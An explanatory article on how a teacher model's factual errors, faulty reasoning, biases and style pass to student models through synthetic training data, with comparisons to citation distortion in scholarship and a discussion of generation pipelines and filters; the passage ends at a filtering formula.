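# How a teacher model's errors and values pass to student models through synthetic training data

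## Teachers, students and synthetic training text

Synthetic training data is text that one language model, the teacher, writes and that developers use to train another, the student. The teacher is also called the generator when the emphasis is on writing the text. Developers of medical and legal models now rely heavily on this method, and some students get all their training in the field from a teacher's text. A student can pick up its teacher's factual errors, bad arguments, prejudices and turns of phrase along with useful knowledge.

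### How a student learns from a teacher's text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text it gives each possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) so that the tokens that really come next in the training text get higher probabilities. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, write the quantity that training maximises as

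L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens the model takes into account, and Θ stands for the parameters. The formula has no term for truth. If the text gives a wrong dose, training raises the probability of the wrong dose by the same arithmetic that would raise the probability of the right one.

Pretraining applies this objective to trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, and produces a general model. Continued pretraining applies the same objective to further text from one field. According to the survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), its purpose in medicine is to build specialist knowledge that later training can use. Fine-tuning uses a smaller set of examples, each typically a question and the answer the developers want. Domain training means continued pretraining or fine-tuning intended to specialise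 a model in one field.

A teacher can supply the text for any stage of training. In the fullest kind of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution over next tokens. But companies that sell access to a model often return only finished text, so developers train the student on that text instead, which is called sequence-level distillation. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that the matching objective then reduces to ordinary fine-tuning, with the teacher's tokens in place of a human author's. The student gets no information about which tokens had a high probability under the teacher and which were selected by a narrow margin.

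A synthetic corpus is a body of text that a model wrote, wholly or mostly. The synthetic share, γ, is the fraction of the training data that a model wrote, from 0 for purely human text to 1 for purely generated text. It is defined separately for each stage of training, so a student pretrained almost entirely on human text can still have γ = 1 in domain training.

### Why specialised fields rely on generated text

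Developers sometimes use synthetic text because too little real text exists on a subject. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026) set out to teach a model the official clinical guidelines of Brazil's public health system. Only 178 guidelines exist, totalling about 5.4 million tokens after trimming. The team used four general-purpose models to rewrite them as paraphrases, encyclopedia-style articles and question-answer pairs, producing about 70 million tokens. They then continued pretraining a 14-billion-parameter model on that text alone (γ = 1), and its score on open questions about the guidelines rose from 27.9% to 86.3%. Developers short of specialist text can sometimes find more of it instead. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) describes a German medical corpus that its developers filtered out of ordinary web pages.

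Hospitals have plenty of text but cannot freely share it. Approval for research on patient records is often slow or never comes, according to *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026). In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding*, Cook, Wyatt and colleagues (2026) trained a model to assign the standard codes that American clinics send to insurers. They generated every patient chart in the training set instead of using real records, so γ is again 1. The model's F1 score for exact diagnosis codes (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and spurious codes) rose from 0.18 to 0.70.

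Cost is another reason to use synthetic text. For *MedPsy*, Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues (2026) trained two models small enough to run on a phone, which required worked answers to 10.2 million medical questions and about 138,500 more from public exam collections. Paying doctors to write them would have been too expensive. Baichuan-M3, a medical model with 235 billion parameters, wrote every answer, so the answer text was entirely synthetic. Generating the data took about 8,000 of the 8,250 GPU hours in the main run.

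Judgments and legal scholarship are plentiful, but they often leave steps of an argument unstated, and a model cannot learn those steps from text that omits them. In *LegalOne*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a single Qwen3 model to spell out the reasoning behind legal papers, commentaries and textbooks, and to paraphrase source texts in several styles. They added the results to a training corpus of roughly 100 billion tokens, with general and legal text in a ratio of 4 to 6.

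*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) tested how much generated text helps a student in general pretraining, using more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. It compared unfiltered web text with web pages rephrased by a 7-billion-parameter model, "textbooks" that the same model wrote from outlines, and mixtures. Students were measured by their loss on held-out text, which falls as a model gets better at predicting that text. Used alone, rephrased text did no better than web text, and textbook-style text did clearly worse. With larger amounts of training data, a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone, and the best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. An 8-billion-parameter generator produced better training text than a 3-billion one, but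 text from a 70-billion one was no better than the 8-billion model's and sometimes worse.

The company PleIAs reports a much better result for γ = 1 in *It's All Training* (2026). It trained models from the first step on almost 80 billion tokens generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. These models beat otherwise identical ones trained on Wikipedia or on educational PDFs by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests, even after the other models had received some extra training in the answer format. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because PleIAs scored question answering and its corpus consists mostly of questions and answers, whereas Kang and colleagues scored the prediction of ordinary prose.

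Average loss is also a poor way to detect inherited errors. A single wrong drug dose is only a token or two among billions, so a student can learn to repeat it while its average loss keeps falling. Kang and colleagues warn that large-scale use of generated text could embed misinformation in models, and their study did not include an audit for bias.

### What a student may inherit

Van Duijn and colleagues list hallucinated facts, inconsistent reasoning and social stereotypes among the faults that generated text carries over from the model that produced it. The text also carries over the model's style. Some hypothetical medical cases show how these differ.

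A factual mistake is the simplest case. For example, the teacher's text gives a child's single dose of paracetamol as 50 milligrams per kilogram instead of the guideline's 15, and the student repeats the figure.

A teacher model can pass on faulty reasoning even when every fact in its text is right. Suppose the text describes a test that catches 99% of cases of a disease and gives a false alarm in 5% of healthy people. It then includes the conclusion that a patient with a positive result almost certainly has the disease. If one person in a thousand has the disease, the true chance is about 2%. A student that learns this reasoning may apply it to tests and diseases not mentioned in the teacher's text.

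Social bias is hard to see in any single document. The heart-attack patients in the teacher's case histories might nearly all be men, and the student might then attribute a woman's chest pain to anxiety. Values show up where medicine leaves a choice open, for example if the teacher's advice on terminal illness always ranks a longer life above a more comfortable one. A stylistic habit might be to end every answer with a recommendation to see a doctor, even an answer about the number of bones in the hand.

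Someone can check a dose in a reference book and a test result by calculation, but detecting bias requires counts over many outputs. Values and style may have no correct answer to compare against, in which case it is only possible to measure how they differ from those of other models.

### One generator is not many authors

A web corpus is full of human mistakes too, but it has many authors, who to some extent err independently. If ten independent authors each write a textbook, and each has a 5% chance of printing the same wrong dose, the chance that most of the ten books are wrong is about three in a million. If one model writes all ten from memory, and there is a 5% chance that its parameters encode the wrong dose, the chance that all ten are wrong is 5%. Agreement among the ten books is therefore good evidence when their authors are independent, but worth about as much as a single book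 when one model wrote them all.

The example oversimplifies both human authors and models. Human authors copy from each other. A model's output varies from sample to sample, so some of its errors are random and tend to cancel out. The problem is systematic errors, which go the same way each time. Grounded generation, where the model rewrites a supplied document, also relies less on memory than closed-book generation, where the model has no source. Still, the training objective responds to repetition, and a model that writes ten million answers repeats its systematic errors many times.

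Common quality checks can miss errors that a teacher makes consistently. One method that van Duijn and colleagues describe is to generate several answers to the same question and see whether they agree, but a mistake that the generator makes every time will pass. Test sets have the same weakness if they come from the same source as the training data. Cook and colleagues tested their coding model on generated charts held back from training, so if their pipeline systematically attached a wrong code, a student that repeated it would be scored as correct. The only evidence independent of the pipeline comes from clinical experts, who approved or rejected the labels on a subset of charts.

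Prompting for variety does not help much. PleIAs found that rotating the instructions to one large model still gave a narrow range of phrasings and formats, and it trained a separate model to write more varied questions. Even where this works, it varies the wording without correcting errors such as a wrong dose.

The evidence for using several teachers as a remedy is mixed. In the Brazilian project, going from one generator to four raised the score on open questions from 66.3% to 86.3%. Abonizio and colleagues credit diversity, but the number of documents also quadrupled, from 4,450 to 17,800, so quantity may explain part of the gain. Vitabile and colleagues held the number of prompts fixed and mixed answers from two teachers. The resulting student scored almost exactly as badly as the worse of the two students that had one teacher each.

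### Inheritance as a causal claim

A student inherits a property when it has that property because of the teacher's output. This means the student would lack the property, or have less of it, if it had been trained on different text.

Resemblance alone cannot establish that a student learned an error from its teacher's synthetic text. If both give the same outdated advice on treating a fever, they may have learned it from the same web pages in pretraining. One of the four Brazilian generators, Qwen3-235B, comes from the same developer as the student, Qwen2.5-14B, so a mistake those two share might well predate the synthetic corpus. The mistake may also be one that small models tend to make regardless of their training data.

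The remedy is a control. If m is the rate at which a student makes some particular mistake, the effect of the teacher's text is

Δ = m(student) − m(control)

and everything depends on the choice of control. A baseline student is a model of the same size trained on the original data without the teacher's output. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) includes a small experiment of this kind, with loss as the measure: pairs of equal-sized models, one trained at γ = 0.9 and the other at γ = 0. Bigger models have a lower loss to begin with, which can hide the harm. With each model's own baseline subtracted, the damage at small and intermediate training budgets turned out to be larger in the bigger models.

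Comparison with a baseline student shows the overall effect of the teacher's text, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a given error from that of the text's other features, such as its topics, format and answer length. To isolate the error's effect, an experimenter needs a clean teacher, a control that lacks the error but is otherwise prepared in the same way. One student then learns from each teacher's text, and the two texts differ, as nearly as possible, only in the error.

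*MedPsy* compares three students that started from the same base model and trained on the same 170,000 prompts, with only the source of the answers changed. On HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that model graders mark against doctors' criteria, the teacher Baichuan-M3 scored 77 and its student 71.0, while another teacher, Fleming-R1, scored 67 and its student 59.5. On multiple-choice exams, Baichuan-M3 led Fleming-R1 by 2.3 points, but its student scored 0.4 points lower than Fleming-R1's. So the choice of teacher caused a difference in open conversation but not in exam knowledge. The comparison doesn't show which feature of the answers was responsible, because the two teachers differ in size, training and manner.

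The Brazilian project's results are hard to interpret without the missing control. On a test with equal numbers of true and false statements, the model answered "true" 49.9% of the time before continued pretraining on the synthetic corpus and 58.9% afterwards. Abonizio and colleagues suggest that the generated text may tend to affirm things, in which case the model would have inherited the habit. That is plausible, but the same kind of training also lowered the model's score for following instructions, and a model that follows instructions less well might drift towards "true" for reasons unrelated to the generators' phrasing. Comparing models trained on two corpora made with the same guidelines and generators, one of them with as many denials as affirmations, would distinguish between these explanations.

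## How errors spread through citations and textbooks

Scholars were repeating each other's mistakes long before language models existed. Because a reference names a claim's supposed source, a researcher can trace the claim back from paper to paper and find where it changed or lacked support.

### How a claim gained authority without new evidence

One of the most detailed cases concerns inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) studied the belief that patients' muscle fibres produce β-amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the fibres. At least 200 journal articles had stated this as likely or as fact, and the belief guided research and treatment trials. Greenberg collected all 242 English-language papers in the PubMed index that addressed it, along with the 675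 citations they made on the subject, and mapped them as a network with papers as points and citations as links. Greenberg marked each citation as supportive, neutral or critical, and noted which papers contained experimental data on the claim.

Ten papers did, and four of them supported the claim. All four came from one laboratory. They did not report how many muscle fibres were affected, and their reagents did not reliably distinguish β-amyloid from the larger protein it is cut from. The other six papers refuted or weakened the claim. Three came from independent laboratories, which together examined 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28. The other seven patients had five affected fibres or fewer, in biopsies that typically contain thousands. Two more papers came from the laboratory behind the supportive ones. It had found some of the same molecules in regenerating muscle in every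 other disease it used for comparison, which suggests that they are a sign of muscle repair in general.

Later authors mostly ignored the critical results. Of 214 citations to these ten papers, 94% went to the four supportive ones, a pattern Greenberg calls citation bias. The same group wrote papers on both sides, so hostility to that group cannot explain the pattern. The group never again cited its own finding that invading immune cells also produce β-amyloid, although it made 104 citations to other experimental papers on the subject.

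Greenberg's second term, amplification, means that support for a claim grows through papers that contain no data on it. Greenberg measured this by counting citation paths, which are chains of citations leading from one paper to another. If a review cites four experimental papers and ten later papers cite the review, those 14 citations create 40 two-step paths to the experiments without any new data. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view reached 21 citations and 28 paths. One review lay on 63% of all paths, and four reviews from one research group lay on 95%.

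Some statements also changed as authors passed them on, which Greenberg calls invention. One experimental paper suggested that β-amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later review cited that paper as proof that the deposits come before other damage. Of 37 citations supporting this claim about timing, nine led to papers with no statement on timing. Another paper reported none of the precursor protein in three of five patients and a few positive fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited it as confirming the belief. Over the next ten years those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive paths. Some authors also cited conference abstracts as if they were full papers, which made the claims look peer reviewed.

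Greenberg found the same habits in grant proposals. He asked the US National Institutes of Health for 27 proposals it had funded and received nine. Eight of the nine contained citation bias or invention, sometimes in the sentence that justified the proposed research.

An algorithm like those that search engines use to rank web pages placed only supportive papers among the ten most authoritative in the real citation network. To see how much citation bias mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which every author who made a supportive claim also cited the comparable critical work available at the time. Five of the six neglected critical papers then gained the same status, so the critical evidence was strong enough to compete for attention if authors had cited it. The simulation measures standing in a network, and Greenberg did not test experimentally whether the claim is true. The study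 also covers one claim, chosen for its importance to patients, so it cannot show how common such networks are. Classifying the statements took judgment, and a second investigator checked the extraction for 17% of the papers.

Greenberg explains how this can happen without dishonesty. Researchers who get negative results rarely have more to write about them, so the results do not get repeated, and authors who rely on reviews may never learn of them. Grant committees also favour a strong hypothesis drawn from the published literature, which rewards researchers who repeat the prevailing view.

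### Repeated misprints as evidence of copying

Greenberg had to read hundreds of papers to establish who relied on whom. Misprints in reference lists are an easier way to detect copying. Two people who independently mistype an article's page number will rarely make the same mistake, so a wrong number that recurs in many papers has probably spread by copying.

Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011), in *Theory of citing*, used this to estimate how many authors consult the papers they cite. Let T be the number of citations of a paper that contain a misprint, and D the number of distinct misprints among them. Then T − D citers repeated a mistake that someone had already made, and presumably copied it. The other D citers made a mistake of their own. With no evidence against them, the estimate counts them as having consulted the original, so the share of citers who did is

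R ≈ D/T

The worked example is a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless, which had 4,301 citations by late 2002. Of these, 196 contained a misprint in the volume, page or year, but there were only 45 distinct misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. The ratio of distinct misprints to total misprints, R, is therefore 45/196 ≈ 0.23. By this estimate, more than three quarters of the citers copied the reference from someone else's list.

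There is an obvious hole in the argument, since a person who makes a new misprint may also have been copying at the time. Simkin and Roychowdhury close it by counting how often each misprint spread. The 45 misprints led to 151 repeats, about 3.4 each. If citers copy correct references as readily as wrong ones, then every reference taken from the original also produces about 3.4 copies on average. One citer in 4.4 therefore consulted the original, which is 0.23 again. A small correction allows for copiers who add new misprints of their own:

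R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D)

Here N is the total number of citations, and the result is 0.22.

The formula comes from a simple model in which each new citer finds the reference in a randomly chosen paper that already cites the work. The citer takes the details from the original with probability R, and otherwise copies them from that paper. Either way, the citer introduces a new misprint with a small probability, about 1% for the 1973 paper. The formula is exact only for a very large number of citations. Correcting for the limited number of citations lowers the estimate of R to 0.17, and computer simulations of the model give 0.15. For twelve well-known physics papers, the formula gives values between 0.11 and 0.58. Pooling all twelve in the simulations gives a median of 0.18, with a 95% probability that the true value is below 0.34.

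Critics objected that some misprints are easier to make than others, so different people might make the same one by accident. About two thirds of the distinct misprints were simple slips, such as one wrong digit or two swapped digits. But a typical reference allows more than fifty such slips. If each had a one in fifty chance, the most popular misprint should have appeared about four times among the 196. It appeared 78 times, which would require a probability of about 0.4 if the repeats were accidental. Some authors also repeated their own earlier misprints, and allowing for this raises the upper estimate for the 1973 paper from 23% to 29%. The citation database introduced errors too. Simkin and Roychowdhury checked 88 references listed as misprinted against the original articles and found that 16 were correct there.

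The weakest step in the argument is the inference that people who copied a reference had not read the paper. Someone may read a paper carefully and still paste its reference from another article. Simkin and Roychowdhury argued in their first paper on the subject, *Read before you cite!*, that this is rare, but they also defined "reader" broadly enough to include anyone who took the reference from a trustworthy source. In their later paper, they concede that the inference cannot be rigorously proved. The misprints are good evidence that most people who cited these papers copied the reference, but much weaker evidence about what they knew of the contents.

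Misquotations can show more directly that content was copied. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe a case traced by Hoerman and Nowicke. Two sociologists, Cole and Cole, quoted a passage from a book by the philosopher Ortega and introduced three distortions. Seven later papers cited Cole and Cole and quoted the passage, and six of them repeated all three distortions. Anyone who had opened Ortega's book would have seen the correct wording. By the same reasoning, when a student model repeats a teacher's unusual mistakes, this suggests that it got them from the teacher.

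### How claims lose their qualifications

In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter from Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University. They had reviewed the files of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among those with no history of it. They concluded that addiction was rare in medical patients without such a history, "despite widespread use of narcotic drugs in hospitals". The letter did not report doses, length of treatment or any follow-up after discharge.

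Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017), in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, found 608 articles that cited the letter. Citations increased markedly after the opioid OxyContin came on the market in 1995. Eleven other letters that the journal printed around the same time had a median of 11 citations. Two reviewers independently judged how each article used the 1980 letter. Of the 608 articles, 439 (72%) cited it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (81%) did not mention that the patients it described had been in hospital. But doctors were by then prescribing opioids for months or years to people with chronic pain at home, and the letter contained no information about them.

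Some authors changed much more than the setting. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* quotes a 1998 article saying that pain patients with no history of abuse are "literally at no risk for addiction", and a 2001 article that counted the letter among "solid data". A 1994 article said the patients had cancer, which Porter and Jick never wrote. David Juurlink, who led the 2017 analysis, also questioned the original number. He told CBS News that hospital databases in 1980 were too limited to rule out missed cases, or cases that were discovered after patients went home.

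Leung and colleagues believe that these citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing doctors' fears of addiction. They counted how authors used the letter but did not measure its effect on prescriptions. In *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, Becker and Fiellin (2017) think the letter alone is unlikely to have had a profound effect on care, and treat it as typical of how drug companies and others swayed opinion. The maker of OxyContin and three of its executives pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction.

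Another thinly supported idea in this literature is "pseudoaddiction", a term doctors coined in 1989 for patients who seem addicted but, on this view, are only seeking relief from undertreated pain. Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, found the term in 224 articles. Only 18 of them added to the idea or questioned it, and they did so on anecdotal or theoretical grounds, without testing it empirically.

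Social scientists call this pattern the Woozle effect. In *Winnie-the-Pooh*, Pooh and Piglet walk around a clump of trees, following what they think are the tracks of an animal called a Woozle. The tracks are their own, so they multiply with each lap. Beverly Houghton introduced the term in 1979 in a discussion of research on violence against women. The next year, Richard Gelles illustrated it with one of his own studies, which others had cited as if its small sample supported conclusions about the whole population. A typical sign of the effect is that "may" in the original becomes "is" in the citation. In 2008, Weiner and Hala found the effect in research on human trafficking. They collected 114 estimates of its extent from 45 publications, and only one of the publications cited original research.

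### How often authors misquote their sources

The amyloid papers and the opioid letter attracted attention because they were bad cases. To measure the ordinary rate of error, researchers sample references from journals and check whether each source supports the claim attached to it. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 such studies covering about 32,000 quotations, where a "quotation" is any claim attributed to a source, whether or not it uses the source's words. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong and that 8.0% are seriously wrong, usually because the source does not support the claim at all. One early study found an unqualified claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome whose cited sources did not mention the syndrome. The same study found a minor error in which a paper reported "42 patients" where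 the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

The rate has not improved since the first studies in the 1980s. An earlier analysis, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), gave a much higher total of 25.4%, mainly because it used a different counting method. Authors often cite the same reference more than once, and some studies reported only the number of references checked. The new analysis estimates how many quotations those references represented. When Baethge and Jergas applied this method to the 28 older studies, the total fell to 17.0%. Results still vary so much between studies that Baethge and Jergas expect a new study to find a rate anywhere between 5% and 46%.

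These figures do not show how many of the errors came from copying, since an author can also misread a source directly. They do include a related practice called secondary quotation, in which an author cites a review or another intermediate work for someone else's finding. It accounts for 5.3% of quotations, and many researchers consider it an error in itself. The opposite practice, in which an author learns of a study through a review but cites only the study, is harder to detect. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* describes this as a way for distorted readings of a source to spread. The author appears to know the original directly, and the citations do not show the review's role.

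Baethge and Jergas note that a quotation can also be accurate when the work it cites is not valid, and their error rates do not count such cases. When a journal retracts a paper, the articles that already cite it do not change, so the error can keep spreading through later papers whose authors never saw the retraction notice.

### Textbooks

Textbook authors usually give fewer references than researchers do, and students seldom check them. *The textbook paradox* (2021), a blog post on a statistics site, describes how nobody wants a textbook that is a few years old, yet authors make new ones mostly by copying from old ones. A new edition may therefore seem to confirm a statement that nobody has checked for decades.

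Copying between textbooks is hard to spot when authors paraphrase, because they change the wording that could reveal it but keep the numbers. A simple count of textbook errors would not separate the errors authors copied from those they made themselves. Like a repeated misprint, an odd detail that recurs from book to book is better evidence of copying, even if the detail is correct.

Textbooks repeat errors quickly and are slow to correct them. Doctors once irradiated healthy infants to prevent sudden infant death, because of a mistaken finding. A leading textbook did not correct that finding until many years after it was discredited, and some doctors continued the treatment for years after the correction. *Data Have a Limited Shelf Life* (2019) finds a related habit in statistics, where authors reuse the same classical data sets from book to book as though data never went out of date.

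### Where the comparison with model training holds and fails

A student model that learns a teacher's errors is much like a scholar who copies a reference from another paper to save the work of looking it up. The student is in a worse position because, unlike the scholar, it has no way to look anything up during ordinary training.

Qualifications can also disappear between teacher and student. If a teacher condenses the 1980 letter into "addiction is rare in patients treated with opioids", a student trained on that sentence cannot learn from it that the patients were in hospital. A checker can detect the omission in grounded generation by comparing the text with the supplied document, but in closed-book generation there is no document to compare it with. The qualification may even have been lost before the teacher wrote anything, since most of the articles that cited the letter left out the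 hospital setting.

A shared mistake is evidence of copying only if it is rare. Simkin and Roychowdhury could assume that a particular wrong digit in a citation was unlikely to recur by chance. But a student model could pick up a common medical misconception from other sources, so finding it in both teacher and student is weak evidence that the teacher passed it on.

Unlike an author, who normally copies a reference whole from one paper, a student model adjusts its probabilities to everything in its training corpus. Suppose that one passage in twenty gives a wrong dose of paracetamol and the others give the right one. An author who copies from a random passage has a 5% chance of printing the wrong dose. An idealised student learns the same proportions. With sampled decoding, which draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, it gives the wrong dose about 5% of the time.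 With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, it gives the right dose every time. But if 60% of the passages give the wrong dose, greedy decoding produces it every time. A student using greedy decoding can therefore suppress a teacher's occasional errors, which a chain of copyists would pass on, but it can also turn a frequent error into a constant one.

A synthetic corpus also tends to lack the citation record that made these investigations possible. Greenberg could find the dead ends because each paper named its sources, and Leung and colleagues could count 608 articles because each one cited the letter. Generated text often cites nothing, and a citation that a model writes from memory may not be the source of the sentence it follows. Developers can keep a provenance record of the model, prompt, source and filter behind each document, but the text alone does not contain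 one. Errors are also harder to correct, because a note on a faulty document in a training corpus does not change a student model already trained on it, whereas the *New England Journal of Medicine* could attach a warning to the 1980 letter that anyone who looks it up will see.

The largest difference is in the number of authors. The amyloid literature was unusually concentrated, with four reviews from one group on 95% of its citation paths, yet it still contained six papers with contrary data, which a patient reader could find, as Greenberg did. If one closed-book generator writes a whole corpus for domain training, the corpus contains no independent experiments, and contrary evidence appears only if the generator happens to produce it. Greenberg's simulated remedy, in which authors give critical papers due weight, works only if such papers exist. A generator can also repeat a wrong claim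 without the incentives that Greenberg describes.

The two kinds of copying also reinforce each other, because teacher models learn from the published literature, including its misquotations. Baethge and Jergas expect that AI could help find quotation errors, but warn that a system that depends on the written record may pass them on. They add that their estimate may be among the last that AI has hardly affected.

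## How a generator's mistakes enter a training corpus

To build a synthetic corpus, a developer chooses topics, writes prompts and sometimes supplies source documents. The developer then samples text from the generator, filters it, removes duplicates and often mixes in human-written text. Each step can add, remove or repeat errors.

### Topics and prompts

A prompt can contain a mistake before the generator responds to it. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (Hosen, 2025) describes an adviser built for people who want to study abroad. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, a weak model by later standards, wrote all 2,676 training and test conversations. A script produced the questions by filling templates with random values, such as a country, a degree level and a source of funding. Nothing ruled out impossible combinations, so the corpus includes a question about a master's degree in data science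 at Harvard Medical School, which has no such programme. Gemini answered as if the programme existed and made up the entry requirements.

Mistakes could also pass from one answer to the next, because each follow-up prompt included a summary of Gemini's previous answer and an instruction to build on it. A requirement that Gemini invented in one answer could then become a premise of the next.

The choice of topics also affects how often the generator has to write about obscure subjects. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write an encyclopedia of about a million articles, starting with the American engineer Vannevar Bush and using the links in each article as subjects for further articles. Wikipedia supported 85% of the claims they checked in articles two links from the start, but only 56% in articles six links away. The share that Wikipedia contradicted stayed at about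 1%, while the share it neither supported nor contradicted grew.

### Closed-book generation

GPT-5-mini wrote these articles from memory, so they show what closed-book generation produces on a large scale, although Saeed and Razniewski wanted to study the model's knowledge, not train a student. Of 1,000 articles they drew at random, 567 had a subject that Wikipedia covers. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten claims from each article and compared them with Wikipedia. It classified 68.4% of the claims as supported, 1.2% as false and 30.5% as undecided. In a separate check, a human annotator agreed with roughly nine in ten of its "supported" and "undecided" verdicts.

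The true error rate could therefore be anywhere between about 1% and 32%. Saeed and Razniewski at first attributed the undecided claims to gaps in Wikipedia rather than hallucination. In a follow-up, *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), they write that such claims may be obscure knowledge or plausible invention, and that the evidence cannot distinguish the two. A developer who wants closed-book text on rare diseases or minor statutes has the same problem, because the claims most useful to a specialised student model are also the hardest to check.

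### Grounded generation

In grounded generation, mistakes can come from the source or from the rewriting. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Signal Live?*, used a language model to rewrite French medical web pages in denser, more technical language. A model is more likely to invent facts when a page has little medical content, so the model first assessed whether each page had enough, and the pipeline discarded those that didn't. The researchers also instructed the model not to invent medical facts. Even so, a judge that audited 501 pairs of source and rewrite flagged invented facts in 9.0%, changed clinical relations in 3.6% and altered negations in 1.6%. It flagged at least one of these faults in 10.4% of pairs.

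One of the examples published by Huang and colleagues shows a subtler change. On a web forum, a customer with bronchitis asks a seller of essential oils about swapping one oil for another, and the seller replies that this seems quite possible. The rewrite, in the style of a pharmacist's information sheet, calls the swap a "validated" change of dosage. They present the rewrite as adding no clinical facts, but it makes a shop's opinion look like professional guidance.

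Some generators are much more faithful to the source than others. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) compares versions of a 1-billion-parameter model that reformatted 1,000 documents. A classifier rated 34.8% of the original model's output as faithful, and 96.1% after further training that rewarded faithfulness. The share of outputs that kept over 80% of the source's named entities, such as people and places, was not part of the reward and rose less, from 62% to 76%.

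Using a source does not guarantee fewer errors than writing from memory. Saeed and Razniewski compared articles that GPT-5-mini wrote from memory with those in Grokipedia, xAI's generated encyclopedia, whose wording is much closer to Wikipedia's. On 1,000 of Wikipedia's most heavily edited subjects, Wikipedia contradicted 0.8% of GPT-5-mini's claims and 1.8% of Grokipedia's. But xAI has not disclosed how it produces the articles, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using a source. Heavily edited subjects also tend to be well known, which favours writing from memory.

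### The audit of Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining

In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used sources more loosely. They found pairs of related documents in a web corpus and trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write the second document of each pair given the first. They then gave this generator documents from the corpus and pretrained a new model on its output and the original documents. The generator learned from the same corpus as the student, so it is not an outside teacher, and its false statements must either come from that corpus or be fabricated during generation.

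The supplied document sets the topic, but nothing makes the generator stick to the document's contents. One real page contains praise for a San Diego coffee house called Caffe Calabria and complaints about the baristas at Café Lestat. A document generated from it describes Café Lestat as a stand-out "by far" and its baristas as amazing.

Yang and colleagues measured factual errors by having a language model judge 10,000 documents from each of three sources. The scale of each run is the total number of tokens the student was trained on.

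| Source | Factual error | No factual error | Not checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real web documents | 1.81% | 66.74% | 31.44% |
| Synthetic, 200-billion-token run | 15.09% | 50.47% | 34.43% |
| Synthetic, 1-trillion-token run | 8.65% | 59.43% | 31.91% |

Most of the documents that the judge could not check were opinions or concerned private or obscure matters. Without them, the error rates are 2.6% for real documents, 23.0% for the smaller run and 12.7% for the larger. Yang and colleagues attribute the larger run's lower error rate to the amount of real text the generator was trained on, which was 10 billion tokens in the smaller run and 50 billion in the larger.

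The judge received no reference text, so its verdicts depended on its memory, and it could have missed misconceptions common on the web in all three groups. It also gave one verdict per document, however many errors the document contained. The gap between real and synthetic text is more reliable than any single figure because the same judge rated both.

### Sampling

Saeed and Razniewski used greedy decoding, so mainly GPT-5-mini's most probable mistakes entered their articles. Hosen and Yang and colleagues used sampling, which also lets in less probable mistakes.

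A technical setting can also create a systematic error. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a test set for which language models wrote false answers in Turkish and English. A length limit shared with another part of the experiment cut one generator's answers to a few words, which made one judge's accuracy appear to differ by 32 points between the languages. This spurious gap persisted when the sample grew from 50 items to 500 because the new items had the same fault.

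### What filters remove

Many filters check the form of a text but not whether its claims are true. Hosen ran five scripts that checked the format of the conversations, looked for duplicates and repeated answers, counted topics and confirmed that the text suited the student's input. Every conversation passed the format check, but no script compared a claim with a source.

de Gibert, Attieh and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Low-Resource MT via Synthetic Data Generation with LLMs*, had GPT-4o translate European Parliament proceedings from English into seven languages with little translated text. Sometimes the model ignored the passage and wrote, in the target language, something like "You have been trained on data up until October 2023". This happened about 9,000 times in Georgian and 4,000 times in Ukrainian, in corpora of roughly two million sentences each. A filter for text in the wrong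 language could not catch it, because the stray sentence was in the right language. The team instead deleted every line containing "2023" from those two corpora.

That worked because the fault had a recognisable form, which most errors lack. The language filter removed only about 0.45% of sentences on average, but a Georgian speaker who rated a sample of 100 translations found about 40% of them unacceptable.

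To catch factual errors, a filter has to judge content, and developers often use another language model for this. Let e be the share of generated items that contain an error, r the share of those errors that the filter catches, and f the share of correct items that it wrongly rejects. As fractions of the original corpus, e(1 − r) is wrong and gets through, while (1 − e)(1 − f) is correct and gets through. The error rate after filtering is therefore

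e′ = e(1 − r) / [e(1 − r) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

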